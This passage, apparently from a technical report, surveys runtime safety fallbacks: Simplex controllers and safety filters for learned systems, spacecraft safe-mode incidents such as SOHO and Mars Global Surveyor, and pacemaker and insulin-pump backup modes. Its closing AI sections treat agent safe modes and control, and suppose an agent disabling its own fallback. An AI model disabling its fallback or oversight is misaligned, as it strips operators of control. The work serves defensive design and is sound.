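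The second case study is a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin from the body, so the baseline controller can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 retraining updates.

These are large improvements, but the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout the rover's training and testing. Eight failures in 1,000 runs is also far too many for a machine without a backup. Each retraining produces a new, untested controller, but the Simplex guarantee covers any advanced controller.

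### Correcting one action at a time

Shields and safety filters let the main controller run the system and change only its unsafe actions. A shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Phan and colleagues describe a shield that a computer can derive from a model of the system and a formal statement of the safety rules, but it works only for systems with finitely many states and actions. A safety filter searches for the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe, and a predictive safety filter also requires the changed action to leave a safe backup plan available.

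The same car, travelling at 20 m/s, is now 42.5 metres from the wall, and its advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². A Simplex system rejects the command and brakes at 5 m/s². A predictive filter would give passengers a much smoother ride by letting the car accelerate at about 1.2 m/s², after which it could still stop in time.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) raises several objections to filters. The filter must solve an optimization problem in every control period, and for many machines nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. If the safety constraints conflict, there may be no solution. Near the edge of the safe region, small disturbances can turn the filter on and off many times a second, which wears out motors and brakes.

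The first two objections are weaker against filters that plan ahead, because such a filter can keep its last safe plan and follow it when the solver fails. Mehmood and colleagues themselves cite an earlier vehicle route-planning method that does this. Black-Box Simplex has the advantage of accepting plans from any kind of controller.

Shielding can also cause a problem during training. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, so the networks learned only from safe actions. These networks later chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad actions never did. The result held for two learning algorithms but covers only one simple machine. It suggests that a controller trained behind a shield may need the shield permanently.

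### Finishing the check in time

A runtime check is useless if the answer comes too late. Henzinger and colleagues derive the timing requirements for a monitor that observes the machine every ε seconds, when the fail-safe response takes h seconds. Each check must finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds. The braking car needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds has to check 4.2 seconds of driving in under 0.1 seconds.

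The F-16 simulation shows how much computation this can take. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the laptop simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, it can look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or more processors would help. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the machine is still safe when a check finishes late, because it follows its stored plan. But if checks are usually late, the machine will spend most of its time carrying out emergency plans.

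Storing earlier proofs can save time. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a small region of states that a computer has proved recoverable in advance. When the advanced controller is about to take the system out of this region, the computer tries to prove that the baseline controller could also recover from the new states. If the proof succeeds, those states join the region permanently. If it fails, the computer searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and adds that sequence to the baseline controller as a patch.

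Maderbacher and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap needed many new proofs, but later laps needed about 40 each. On a desktop computer, a new proof took less than a second, and a decision that needed no new proof took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof would take too long, the baseline controller can drive while the proof runs in the background. Patching is much slower. Ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so they recommend patching in a simulator before deployment.

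Jäger and colleagues do the slow calculations in advance but keep the results separate for different conditions. They use a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. For each backup controller, a laptop takes about 100 minutes to compute the region of states from which the robot can recover on gentle bends, on sharp ones, and so on. While the robot drives, the decision module combines only the regions for the bends ahead, so a hairpin elsewhere on the route does not restrict the robot on a straight. The main controller stays in charge as long as at least one backup could recover. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

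Saving computing time can also weaken the guarantee. For a pendulum with a control period of 4 milliseconds, Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state and skipped predicting the next one, though they acknowledge that a guarantee of stability needs this prediction. They skipped it because computing time was short and their region was conservative, and this caused no trouble in their experiments.

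### When the model is wrong

Every method in this section uses a model to predict what the machine will do, and the delivery robot shows what can happen when the model is too simple. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, even though a fault reversed the main controller's steering in every run. The decision module looked only one control period ahead, as the theory allows. Jäger and colleagues then injected the same kind of fault into the real robot. The equations leave out its wheel slip and the delay in its motors. The table gives the largest distance from the path over three circular tracks, in metres, against a limit of one metre.

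| How far ahead the module looked | Backup with the wider recoverable region | Faster backup | Both backups available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Looking further ahead solved the problem, but the team found how far by experiment, so the evidence that the real robot is safe now comes from tests and no longer from the proof. With a half-second look-ahead, two backups also did worse than one, with the module sometimes switching straight to the faster backup. In the final test, a neural network drove the robot on an outdoor track while the module looked 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path and needed about one short intervention per run, but there were only three runs.

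Mehmood and colleagues reply that proofs made in advance also assume an accurate model, so a runtime check is no worse in this respect. A runtime check can also allow for some error. When they added small random disturbances to the positions and speeds of seven robots, the check took about 2 milliseconds. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not react to events, so the set of possible states grows the further ahead the check extends. A baseline controller is less affected because it reads its sensors and corrects its course. With a poor model, a long stored plan will fail its check more often.

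### When the monitor makes the same mistake

If a car's decision module uses the same neural network as the advanced controller to detect obstacles, both will miss any obstacle that the network misses, and the safety check will still pass. Nesti and colleagues partly avoid this by basing their rover's safety decisions only on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, while the advanced controller also uses a camera.

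An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives the car a second obstacle detector that uses lidar and ordinary geometry. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle taller than a minimum height that increases with distance. If the main system misses such an obstacle, the car brakes to a stop. But the second detector does not account for lanes, so the car also stops for vehicles parked safely to one side.

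*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the main system's lane detection, even though safety standards prohibit that layer from relying on unverified machine learning. The design allows this only for functions that neither feed into the main obstacle detector nor depend on it. If the safety layer shared a preprocessing step with the main detector, for example, one fault could disable both.

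In the simulations, the main system always failed to detect an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs, while the cars protected by Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the unprotected car finished all ten runs, Perception Simplex finished one, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the route planner before overriding the planner, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

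The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, sensors work and lane detection is correct. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is riskier than the old one. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but their own formula does not support this in general. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults occur, the risk rises from f₁ to

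f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

If f₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.9, the risk rises from 20% to 85%, compared with 92% for a car with no safety layer.

The two faults may also tend to occur together. The rule forbids any path from one function to the other but allows both to depend on the same input. In the tests, a single driving model detected lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so heavy rain could plausibly spoil both outputs. Bansal and colleagues answer that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But that does not justify also losing the obstacle protection that Perception Simplex would still have provided.

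Zheng and colleagues expect similar trouble with foundation models. Safety rules are about things like pedestrians and distances, so a monitor needs a component that extracts these from raw sensor data, and that component can be wrong. They recommend that it report when it is uncertain or its working conditions no longer hold. A monitor could then treat "unknown" as a reason to fall back, but this would not help when the component misidentifies an object with high confidence.

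## Spacecraft safe mode: shut down and wait for help

The fallbacks described so far all need a model that predicts where the machine is heading. After an unexplained fault, a spacecraft's operators may have no such model, because they don't know what has broken. Spacecraft engineers therefore use a less demanding fallback called safe mode, in which the spacecraft shuts down everything it does not need for survival and waits for instructions. It has to maintain its power, temperature and radio contact while people on the ground diagnose the fault.

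Safe mode makes sense because little usually happens in space. A spacecraft coasting between planets can do nothing for a day without hitting anything, so one simple response can cover many faults, including some that nobody foresaw. It also gives people on the ground time to work on the problem with simulators and old data. For this reason, SOHO, a solar observatory built in Europe and operated by NASA, has an emergency mode that should keep it safe for at least 48 hours. Distance is another reason to use safe mode, since a signal takes nine hours to travel to Pluto and back, and nobody on Earth can steer a probe out of an emergency there.

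### How a spacecraft enters safe mode

New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, is a fairly typical example. *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, by Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, describes the probe's onboard software, which checked 126 rules at launch. Most rules compare a measurement with a limit and fire only if the measurement stays beyond the limit for a set time, so a noisy reading or a brief change during a planned turn does not stop the mission. One rule uses the fuel tank's pressure and temperature to detect propellant leaks. Another fires if the next set of commands is missing.

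A crashed computer cannot check rules, so the main computer also emits a pulse once a second. If the pulse stops for 180 seconds, the fault-protection system switches on the backup computer and puts it in charge. A computer reset can also trigger safe mode. One put SOHO into its emergency mode in November 1999, and ESA's *SOHO in safe mode* (1999) reports that operators quickly regained control.

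Silence from Earth is also a trigger. A lost-command timer measures the time since the spacecraft last received a command and resets with each new one. If the timer reaches its limit, the software assumes a fault on board, such as a dead receiver or a badly pointed antenna, and tries to restore contact. The software can't distinguish such a fault from a week when mission control sent nothing, so operators have to keep sending commands. If the limit is short, a ground station problem could stop the mission unnecessarily, but a long limit means a spacecraft with a broken receiver waits a long time before trying anything else.

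When a serious fault triggers safe mode, the spacecraft suspends its planned activities and turns off its instruments. Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, entered safe mode twice during a flyby on April 4, 2025, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, as designed.

Most spacecraft then have to turn their solar panels towards the Sun before the batteries run down. New Horizons gets its electricity from decaying plutonium, so it first points its main antenna at Earth. In safe mode it receives commands at about 8 bits per second and replies at 10, at least a hundred times slower than its normal link from Pluto. A 1,000-character status message takes over 13 minutes to send, but a slow signal is easier to pick out from the noise.

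New Horizons needs its star trackers and a stored table of positions to point at Earth. If these fail, or the lost-command timer runs out, it turns towards the Sun and transmits a tone that means only that something is badly wrong. The tone can still reach Earth because, seen from Pluto, Earth is always within two degrees of the Sun, and the probe's medium-gain antenna works up to four degrees off target. Both of the probe's safe modes have to heat the thrusters that turn it, so they use as much power as a course correction.

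Operators bring a spacecraft out of safe mode in stages. To recover SOHO from its emergency mode, they first command a mode in which the main computer points the spacecraft at the Sun, and later return it to normal work. After Juno entered safe mode twice in 2025, the team restored the fast radio link and ran software diagnostics before retrieving the data from around the time of the fault.

### Few sensors and protected code

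A fault that triggers safe mode may have damaged the computer, its memory or a sensor, so engineers try to make safe mode depend on as few parts as possible. SOHO's emergency mode runs on hard-wired analog circuits outside the main computer and needs only thrusters, Sun sensors and one gyroscope, an instrument that measures rotation. New Horizons has a simple decoder on its radio card that can reset the main computer, or switch equipment on and off, even when that computer is not working.

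Memory needs protection for a similar reason. Operators change a spacecraft's software and settings by radio throughout the mission, and any upload can contain a mistake. Hard-wired circuits and code in read-only memory survive a bad upload. But engineers cannot easily correct such code after launch, so it has to be simple enough to get right beforehand. Settings are harder to protect because some of them, such as the direction of the Earth, have to change during the mission.

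### New Horizons in July 2015

On July 4, 2015, mission control lost contact with New Horizons, ten days before it was due at Pluto. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports NASA's explanation from a briefing. The main computer was compressing science data while writing the flyby commands to permanent memory, which overloaded the processor. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and sent a signal to Earth. According to NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*, mission control regained contact after 81 minutes, and a review board met 45 minutes later.

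NASA traced the incident to a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands and found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft. The flyby commands were ready to start on July 7, as planned. The mission lost 30 nonessential observations out of the 496 due between July 4 and the end of the close approach. Some were lost because the lead scientist, Alan Stern, chose to skip the remaining early observations so that the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby.

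Safe mode worked as intended, but in fairly easy conditions. The backup computer was healthy, the engineers soon recognized what had gone wrong, and they had three days to fix it.

### When stopping would lose the mission

If the same overload had put New Horizons into safe mode on July 14, the probe would have flown past Pluto with its instruments idle and no way to go back. To prevent this, the mission planned to keep the probe in a special Encounter State from seven days before closest approach until two days after it, as Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. In that state, the onboard rules try to correct a fault while the planned observations continue, instead of switching to safe mode.

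Planners still had to allow for faults. Lakdawalla reports that a restarted computer would need about seven minutes to rejoin the sequence, so they scheduled every top-priority observation more than once and kept these observations at least seven minutes apart. They also started the sequence early enough that, if the probe entered safe mode just before it began, the team could diagnose the fault and return the probe to the sequence before the most important observations.

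Encounter State was itself a risk because it had rarely been used in flight, so the team rehearsed with the real spacecraft. In 2012 they rehearsed the 22 hours around closest approach, leaving out the later part because it might have pointed instruments too near the Sun. They ran a longer rehearsal in 2013.

Operators suppress safe mode when shutting down to wait for help would be dangerous, even though a fault may be more likely than usual at those times. A spacecraft entering orbit, for example, must fire its engine at the right moment to slow down, or it will fly past the planet. Cassini's operators suppressed safe mode during its entry into orbit around Saturn because a critical failure at that point would have meant losing most of the mission anyway. Juno was already orbiting Jupiter when it entered safe mode in 2025, during its 71st close approach, so shutting down put only the rest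 of that flyby at risk.

### SOHO: the gyroscope that was off

Operators lost the SOHO spacecraft in June 1998, although it had no fault on board. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) traced the loss entirely to errors on the ground.

Three gyros measure SOHO's roll about the axis that points at the Sun. The emergency mode uses gyro A, and gyro B detects a dangerously fast roll. Gyros wear out, so in February 1997 the operations team changed a command sequence to let them stop gyro A when they did not need it. An engineer from the manufacturer had told them by email that whenever they stopped it, they also had to enable a software function that would restart it in an emergency, but whoever changed the sequence left that step out. Nobody outside the team knew about the change, and nobody used the new option for 16 months.

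The team first used the command sequence on June 24, 1998, during a schedule that packed several shifts' work into one continuous run. From then on, the emergency mode depended on a gyro that was not spinning. An error in another command sequence made gyro B's readings 20 times too high, which triggered the emergency mode.

| Eastern time, June 24–25 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | Gyro B's false reading triggers the emergency mode |
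| 9:25 p.m. | Operators begin the recovery, and correct gyro B's setting 27 minutes later |
| 10:34 p.m. | Thrusters fire to correct a roll that does not exist |
| 10:35 p.m. | Gyro B registers the roll the thrusters have caused, and the emergency mode starts again |
| 11:53 p.m. | Operators switch off gyro B |
| 12:35 a.m. | The thrusters again start to spin the spacecraft |
| 12:38 a.m. | SOHO drifts too far from the Sun, and the emergency mode starts a third time |
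| 12:43 a.m. | Operators lose contact |

The thrusters fired because of a routine correction. The computer adjusted gyro readings for a small known drift, which for gyro A was about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. Gyro A had stopped and read zero, so the computer treated the adjustment itself as a slow roll, which added up to about a seventh of a degree after a quarter of an hour. The thrusters fired to cancel this apparent roll and kept firing because the stopped gyro could not measure their effect.

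After the second emergency, gyro A showed no roll and gyro B showed a changing one. The operators decided that gyro B was broken, though its reading was correct, and switching it off removed the protection against a fast roll. They skipped the formal review that their rules required before such a step. The board found that the operators could have saved the spacecraft at any time in those five hours by checking whether gyro A was spinning. The instructions called for this check, and the onboard computer had stored the readings from just before each emergency.

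The emergency mode could hold for 48 hours, but the operators started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. The board thought they had become overconfident because a similar shortcut in March had led to a second emergency but no lasting damage. According to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), a simulator had checked each change separately but never all of them together.

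Engineers eventually recovered SOHO, and by December 1998 all its instruments were working, although the SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) recorded that it no longer had a spare roll gyro. Its emergency mode had used a single gyro, which kept the mode simple but also meant that one omitted command could disable the mode.

### Mars Global Surveyor: a battery in the Sun

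Mars Global Surveyor had worked for ten years when its contingency mode, its version of safe mode, helped to destroy it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, starts the story with a harmless discrepancy. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in an emergency. They updated the two redundant control systems separately, with slightly different numerical precision. When a later memory readout revealed the difference, they tried to tidy it up, and in June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. The board reconstructed what followed:

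1. The misplaced data disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction. Neither error had any visible effect for five months.
2. On November 2, 2006, a command to turn the panels away from the Sun, for temperature control, drove one of them against its mechanical stop.
3. The fault-protection software registered a stuck panel and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
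4. In that mode, the spacecraft's orientation exposed one battery directly to the Sun, and the battery overheated.
5. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short on every orbit.
6. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both probably ran down within 12 hours.
7. The antenna, following its corrupted setting, pointed away from Earth, so controllers could not see the problem or send a remedy.

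At the last contact, the panel was moving freely on its backup controller and nothing suggested immediate danger. The response to the fault therefore did much more damage than the fault. The upload was only part of the cause. The board listed the orientation for a stuck panel as a design weakness because it was thermally unsafe for a battery. It also found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. Space.com reported that the board advised other missions to review all non-routine uploads and check their contingency modes for overheating.

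### Two recent cases

Safe mode helps only if the onboard software detects a fault and can still respond to it. In July 2025 the European probe Juice, on its way to Jupiter, went silent although all its systems were healthy. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025) attributes the silence to a timer that resets to zero every 16 months. The software that controls the radio amplifier was using the timer when it reset, so the amplifier stayed off.

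Juice was due to reset itself automatically 14 days later. An automatic reset is a useful safeguard against lost contact because nobody has to diagnose the fault first, but the team did not want to lose two weeks of preparation for a Venus flyby on August 31. They sent commands blind. Each command took 11 minutes to arrive, and any sign that it had worked took another 11 minutes to come back. Six attempts to steer the antenna failed. After nearly 20 hours, a command to turn on the amplifier got through.

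Proba-3, a European mission in which two spacecraft fly in formation to study the Sun, had a worse failure in February 2026. ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) reports that an anomaly made one of the two, the Coronagraph, lose its orientation and stopped it from entering safe mode. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun and its battery drained. The spacecraft then dropped into a more basic survival mode, in which it ran minimal electronics and transmitted nothing. ESA assembled a team of experts, who used telescopes and radar to find the spacecraft and study its slow spin. They hoped to send commands when sunlight on the panel might briefly power the receiver.

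Contact returned after more than a month, and ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) describes the Coronagraph as stable in safe mode while engineers checked it for damage. According to an ESA statement quoted on the website Behind the Black, the team patched the root cause in the software and then repeated the operation that had started the problem. On June 4 the two spacecraft flew in formation again, and images confirmed that the Coronagraph's main instrument was undamaged, according to ESA (2026).

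### What carries over to systems that learn

A safe mode for an AI agent might stop it from starting new actions, preserve its logs, keep a channel open to its operators and wait. The code for this should not call the model, read the agent's memory or depend on the tools the agent was using, since any of these may be what has failed. The SOHO case also shows that operators need a way to see whether the fallback depends on an idle component before they switch it off to save money or reduce wear.

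Protecting the fallback code matters even more for an agent that can edit files or change its own configuration, because the agent could disable its fallback without anyone sending a bad upload. The fallback should be stored where neither the agent nor routine updates can write to it. Some of its settings, such as whom to alert, will still have to change, and the loss of Mars Global Surveyor is a good reason to test the fallback after each change.

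On a spacecraft, a lost-command timer starts an attempt to restore contact when commands stop arriving. The timer is easy to copy for an AI agent, but an agent that has received nothing from its supervisor for an hour should probably also lose its permission to act, because unlike a coasting probe, it can do a lot of harm while out of contact.

Many deployed systems cannot wait for help as long as a spacecraft can. Few businesses would accept a customer-service assistant that goes offline for two days while engineers study its logs. A pacemaker cannot stop at all, so its backup mode has to keep pacing. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data may leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had continued.

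AI developers also cannot give every machine the attention that Proba-3 received, because one team may be responsible for millions of sessions. If all the sessions run the same faulty software, they may all stop at once, but a single diagnosis may be enough to fix them all, an advantage that spacecraft engineers rarely have. Agents that have each built up their own memory are more like spacecraft, because each can go wrong in its own way, but there are too many of them for a team to investigate each one so closely.

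## Medical devices: a reduced function that cannot stop

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to the heart when the heart's own beat is too slow or missing. Patients with almost no beat of their own depend on these pulses, and some would faint within seconds and could die if the pacemaker stopped. A pacemaker therefore cannot shut down nearly everything and wait for help, as a spacecraft in trouble can. Its fallback must keep delivering a fixed minimum of treatment.

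### What a pacemaker falls back to

A modern pacemaker may pace the heart faster when the patient climbs stairs, and it may coordinate the heart's upper and lower chambers. Resynchronization pacemakers, which treat some patients with heart failure, also make the two lower chambers contract together. Doctors adjust these functions for each patient.

In backup mode, a pacemaker drops most of its normal functions. Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific all use a scheme called VVI, in which the pacemaker senses beats in a lower chamber of the heart and sends a pulse only if none arrives in time. The backup rate is 65 beats per minute in one Medtronic family, 67 in Abbott's devices and 72.5 in Boston Scientific's.

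Boston Scientific calls its version Safety Mode. According to the company's manuals, a dedicated circuit called the Safety Core runs this mode with as little hardware as possible, independently of the main processor, program code and memory. The design follows the same reasoning as Sha's simple baseline controller. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) lists the mode's settings, which doctors cannot change. Each setting has a drawback for some patients.

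| Setting | Value in Safety Mode | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers paced | Lower chambers only | The upper and lower chambers may beat out of step |
| Rate | 72.5 per minute | The rate does not rise with exertion |
| Electrical path | Between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's case | The device also picks up signals from chest muscles |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 millivolts, with automatic adjustment | The device may mistake those signals for heartbeats |
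| Strength of pulse | 5 volts for 1 millisecond | The battery drains faster and other muscles may twitch |

The third and fourth settings are dangerous in combination. If the pacemaker registers the signal from a tensed chest muscle as a heartbeat, it withholds its next pulse. A patient with an adequate heartbeat of their own may not notice, but the heart of a patient who depends on the pacemaker stops until the signal ends. A less sensitive device could miss real heartbeats and send pulses on top of them, which can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. No single setting is best for everyone, but a fallback with fixed settings has to use the same one for every patient.

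Three system resets within 48 hours trigger Safety Mode. Counting resets is a simple way to detect a failing component without identifying it, but healthy components can also cause resets. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Safety Advisory Medtronic Percepta CRT-P MRI SureScan* (2018) describes a timing clash between a diagnostic function and a safety feature in about 7,803 US resynchronization pacemakers. The clash could cause a reset during a short nightly check, and repeated resets could switch the device to basic pacing of one lower chamber. The patient would then lose the resynchronization the device was implanted to provide.

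### Updating software inside a patient

In August 2017, the FDA, the US medical device regulator, approved a security update for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, by then owned by Abbott. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that a skilled attacker close to the patient could get around the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands by radio, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Nobody knew of any patient harmed in this way. About 465,000 implanted devices in the United States needed the update.

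According to the FDA's notice, relayed in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, patients had to visit a clinic for the firmware update. Installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in backup mode at 67 beats per minute. It then returned to its earlier settings. The notice also gave the failure rates St. Jude had observed in previous firmware updates. The last column of the table applies these rates to all 465,000 devices.

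| What could go wrong | Earlier rate | Expected number if every device had the update |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The first is an automatic rollback that keeps the patient's heart beating but also brings back the security hole. For the second, doctors had to print or save each patient's settings beforehand. The third leaves the device with no fallback of its own, so the FDA advised doctors to consider treating dependent patients where staff could provide temporary pacing from outside the body and a replacement device.

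The update caused more problems than those rates suggested, but no reported disasters. According to Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018), about 0.62% of devices got stuck in backup mode after an incomplete update, nearly four times the earlier rate of failed updates. Abbott's technical staff restored the old firmware or completed the update in every case. About 0.14% of patients felt discomfort, such as twitching near the device, during backup mode. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit and none had a pacing failure. That is reassuring about common faults, but most studies would miss a complete failure, which at the earlier rate would affect only about one device in 33,000.

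A crude backup mode is good enough for nearly all patients for three minutes in a clinic. Boston Scientific's recall concerned patients whose devices entered such a mode at home and could not leave it.

### The Accolade recall

In December 2024, Boston Scientific warned doctors about some of its Accolade pacemakers. Variations in processing part of the battery had left too much lithium salt in it, which could raise the battery's internal resistance late in its life. The battery could still power ordinary pacing. But when the pacemaker used its radio, which takes much more power, the voltage could drop far enough to reset the device. After three resets in 48 hours, the pacemaker entered Safety Mode.

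About 70% of these events happened during clinic checks of the pacemaker. A routine check could therefore switch a pacemaker that was still pacing properly to a much worse mode, and FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* states that the change cannot be reversed. The Heart Rhythm Alliance, a patients' charity, describes Safety Mode as only a temporary measure until the pacemaker is replaced.

Waiting for replacement surgery and undergoing it are both risky too. Safety Mode's strong pulses drain an already failing battery, so the usual three-month reserve for arranging surgery may not last. During the operation, the surgeon's electrical cutting tool can produce signals that stop the pacing. Lifting the pacemaker out of the chest also breaks the electrical path that runs through its case. A patient at home may not know about these risks because only a clinic visit or the remote monitoring system can reveal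 that a pacemaker is in Safety Mode, according to FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024).

The first warning covered about 203,000 devices built before September 2018, with 697 confirmed malfunctions and two deaths. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reported 1,360 Safety Mode events among about 1.84 million devices distributed worldwide, including 291 events in devices outside the original group. By March 18, 2026, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries. Many of the injuries were probably early replacement operations, which Boston Scientific names as the most common outcome.

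One event per 1,350 devices is rare, but the consequences can be severe. Boston Scientific cites a study by Caughron and colleagues of patients whose condition made Safety Mode risky. After their pacemakers entered it, 52% had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall with injury, a pause in the heartbeat, or death.

### Was Safety Mode worse than other backup modes?

Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025) searched an FDA database of adverse event reports from 2021 to 2024 for *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*. They found 574 major events in pacemakers that had entered a backup mode. Safety Mode accounted for 525 of them, Abbott's backup mode for 31, Medtronic's for 18 and Biotronik's for none. They concluded that Safety Mode may be unsafe for patients who depend on their pacemaker, mainly because it is so sensitive.

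The totals alone don't prove this. A battery fault was pushing Boston Scientific's pacemakers into Safety Mode, so one would expect more events even if all the backup modes were equally safe. The comparison also lacks a count of how many pacemakers of each make entered backup mode without incident.

Reports of patients fainting are better evidence. In a search that went back to 2014, Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, found 354 fainting events in Safety Mode, and the reports of 204 of them described withheld pulses or false sensing. None of the reports of the 71 fainting events in the Abbott and Medtronic modes described either problem. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it does not depend on the number of devices in each mode. Publicity about Safety Mode may have led doctors to look for the problem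 and report it more often, but this would hardly explain why no reports of fainting in the other modes described it.

Boston Scientific's older Ingenio pacemakers had the same fault. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update 2021 Advisory Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) describes the same sequence of high battery resistance, three resets and Safety Mode in those devices. Hauser and colleagues add that in 2023 the company acknowledged pauses in pacing and three deaths among Ingenio patients who depended on pacing.

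### Keeping pacemakers out of Safety Mode

At first the only remedy was surgery. Boston Scientific advised doctors to replace the pacemakers of at-risk patients in the affected group once four years or less of battery life remained. Remote monitoring used the radio that caused the resets, but the company preferred replacing pacemakers to cutting back on monitoring, because doctors need monitoring to find out that a device has a problem.

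In August 2025, the company released software that works in two stages:

1. Once a day, the pacemaker turns on its radio for a few milliseconds and measures how the battery responds. If resistance is rising, it alerts the doctor.
2. If the battery gets worse and nobody has replaced the device, the pacemaker disables its wireless link before the resets can begin. Doctors can then reach it only by holding a wand against the patient's chest.

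The test uses about one day of battery life per ten years. Safety Mode keeps its old settings, and the software reduces the danger by making a switch to that mode less likely.

Within weeks, Boston Scientific found two faults in the new software. The second stage did not turn off the brief automatic wake-ups that start a remote monitoring session, and these could still trigger Safety Mode in a pacemaker with a weak battery, although less often than a full session could. The daily test could also misread a healthy pacemaker's battery when a magnet was nearby and shut off the wireless link. A second release in March 2026 fixed both faults, along with a third that the company had found internally and no patient had reported.

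With the new release, a wand check can still trigger Safety Mode in some types of device late in their battery life, in dependent patients without remote monitoring. The battery alert may also be too sensitive, which could lead doctors to remove pacemakers unnecessarily. The company is working on another update.

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Unlike pacemakers, which mostly follow settings that a doctor has chosen, automated insulin delivery systems for type 1 diabetes change their own behaviour all day. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to control a pump. The pump also has a preset basal rate, the background flow of insulin that the patient and doctor have chosen for each part of the day. The algorithm raises, lowers or suspends that flow, and in some systems it also gives extra doses. Some algorithms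 also adapt over days. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, for example, which the FDA approved in 2016, accounts for how much insulin the patient has recently used.

In Phan and colleagues' simulated pancreas, the baseline controller could only turn off the insulin pump. That is the right response to an overdose, but several hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Commercial systems therefore usually revert to a steady flow of insulin.

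Tandem's Control-IQ returns to the preset insulin rate after 20 minutes without sensor readings. The MiniMed 670G first delivers a fixed rate, based on the patient's recent needs, for up to 90 minutes, then switches to the preset rate if nobody has resolved the problem. This process starts when sensor readings are lost, or when the algorithm has spent four hours at its maximum rate or two and a half hours at its minimum. If hours at either limit have not corrected the patient's glucose, the sensor may be faulty or the tube may be blocked. The pump switches without identifying the cause, but if the tube is blocked, the preset rate will not reach the patient either.

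OpenAPS, an open-source insulin delivery system that patients assemble themselves, needs no component to decide when to fall back. Its algorithm never changes the pump's preset insulin rate and sends only temporary rates that expire, typically after 30 minutes. If the computer crashes, the last temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to the preset one. A bad command can still do harm for half an hour, but the fallback works even if the crash goes undetected. An operator could give an AI agent permissions that expire in the same way.

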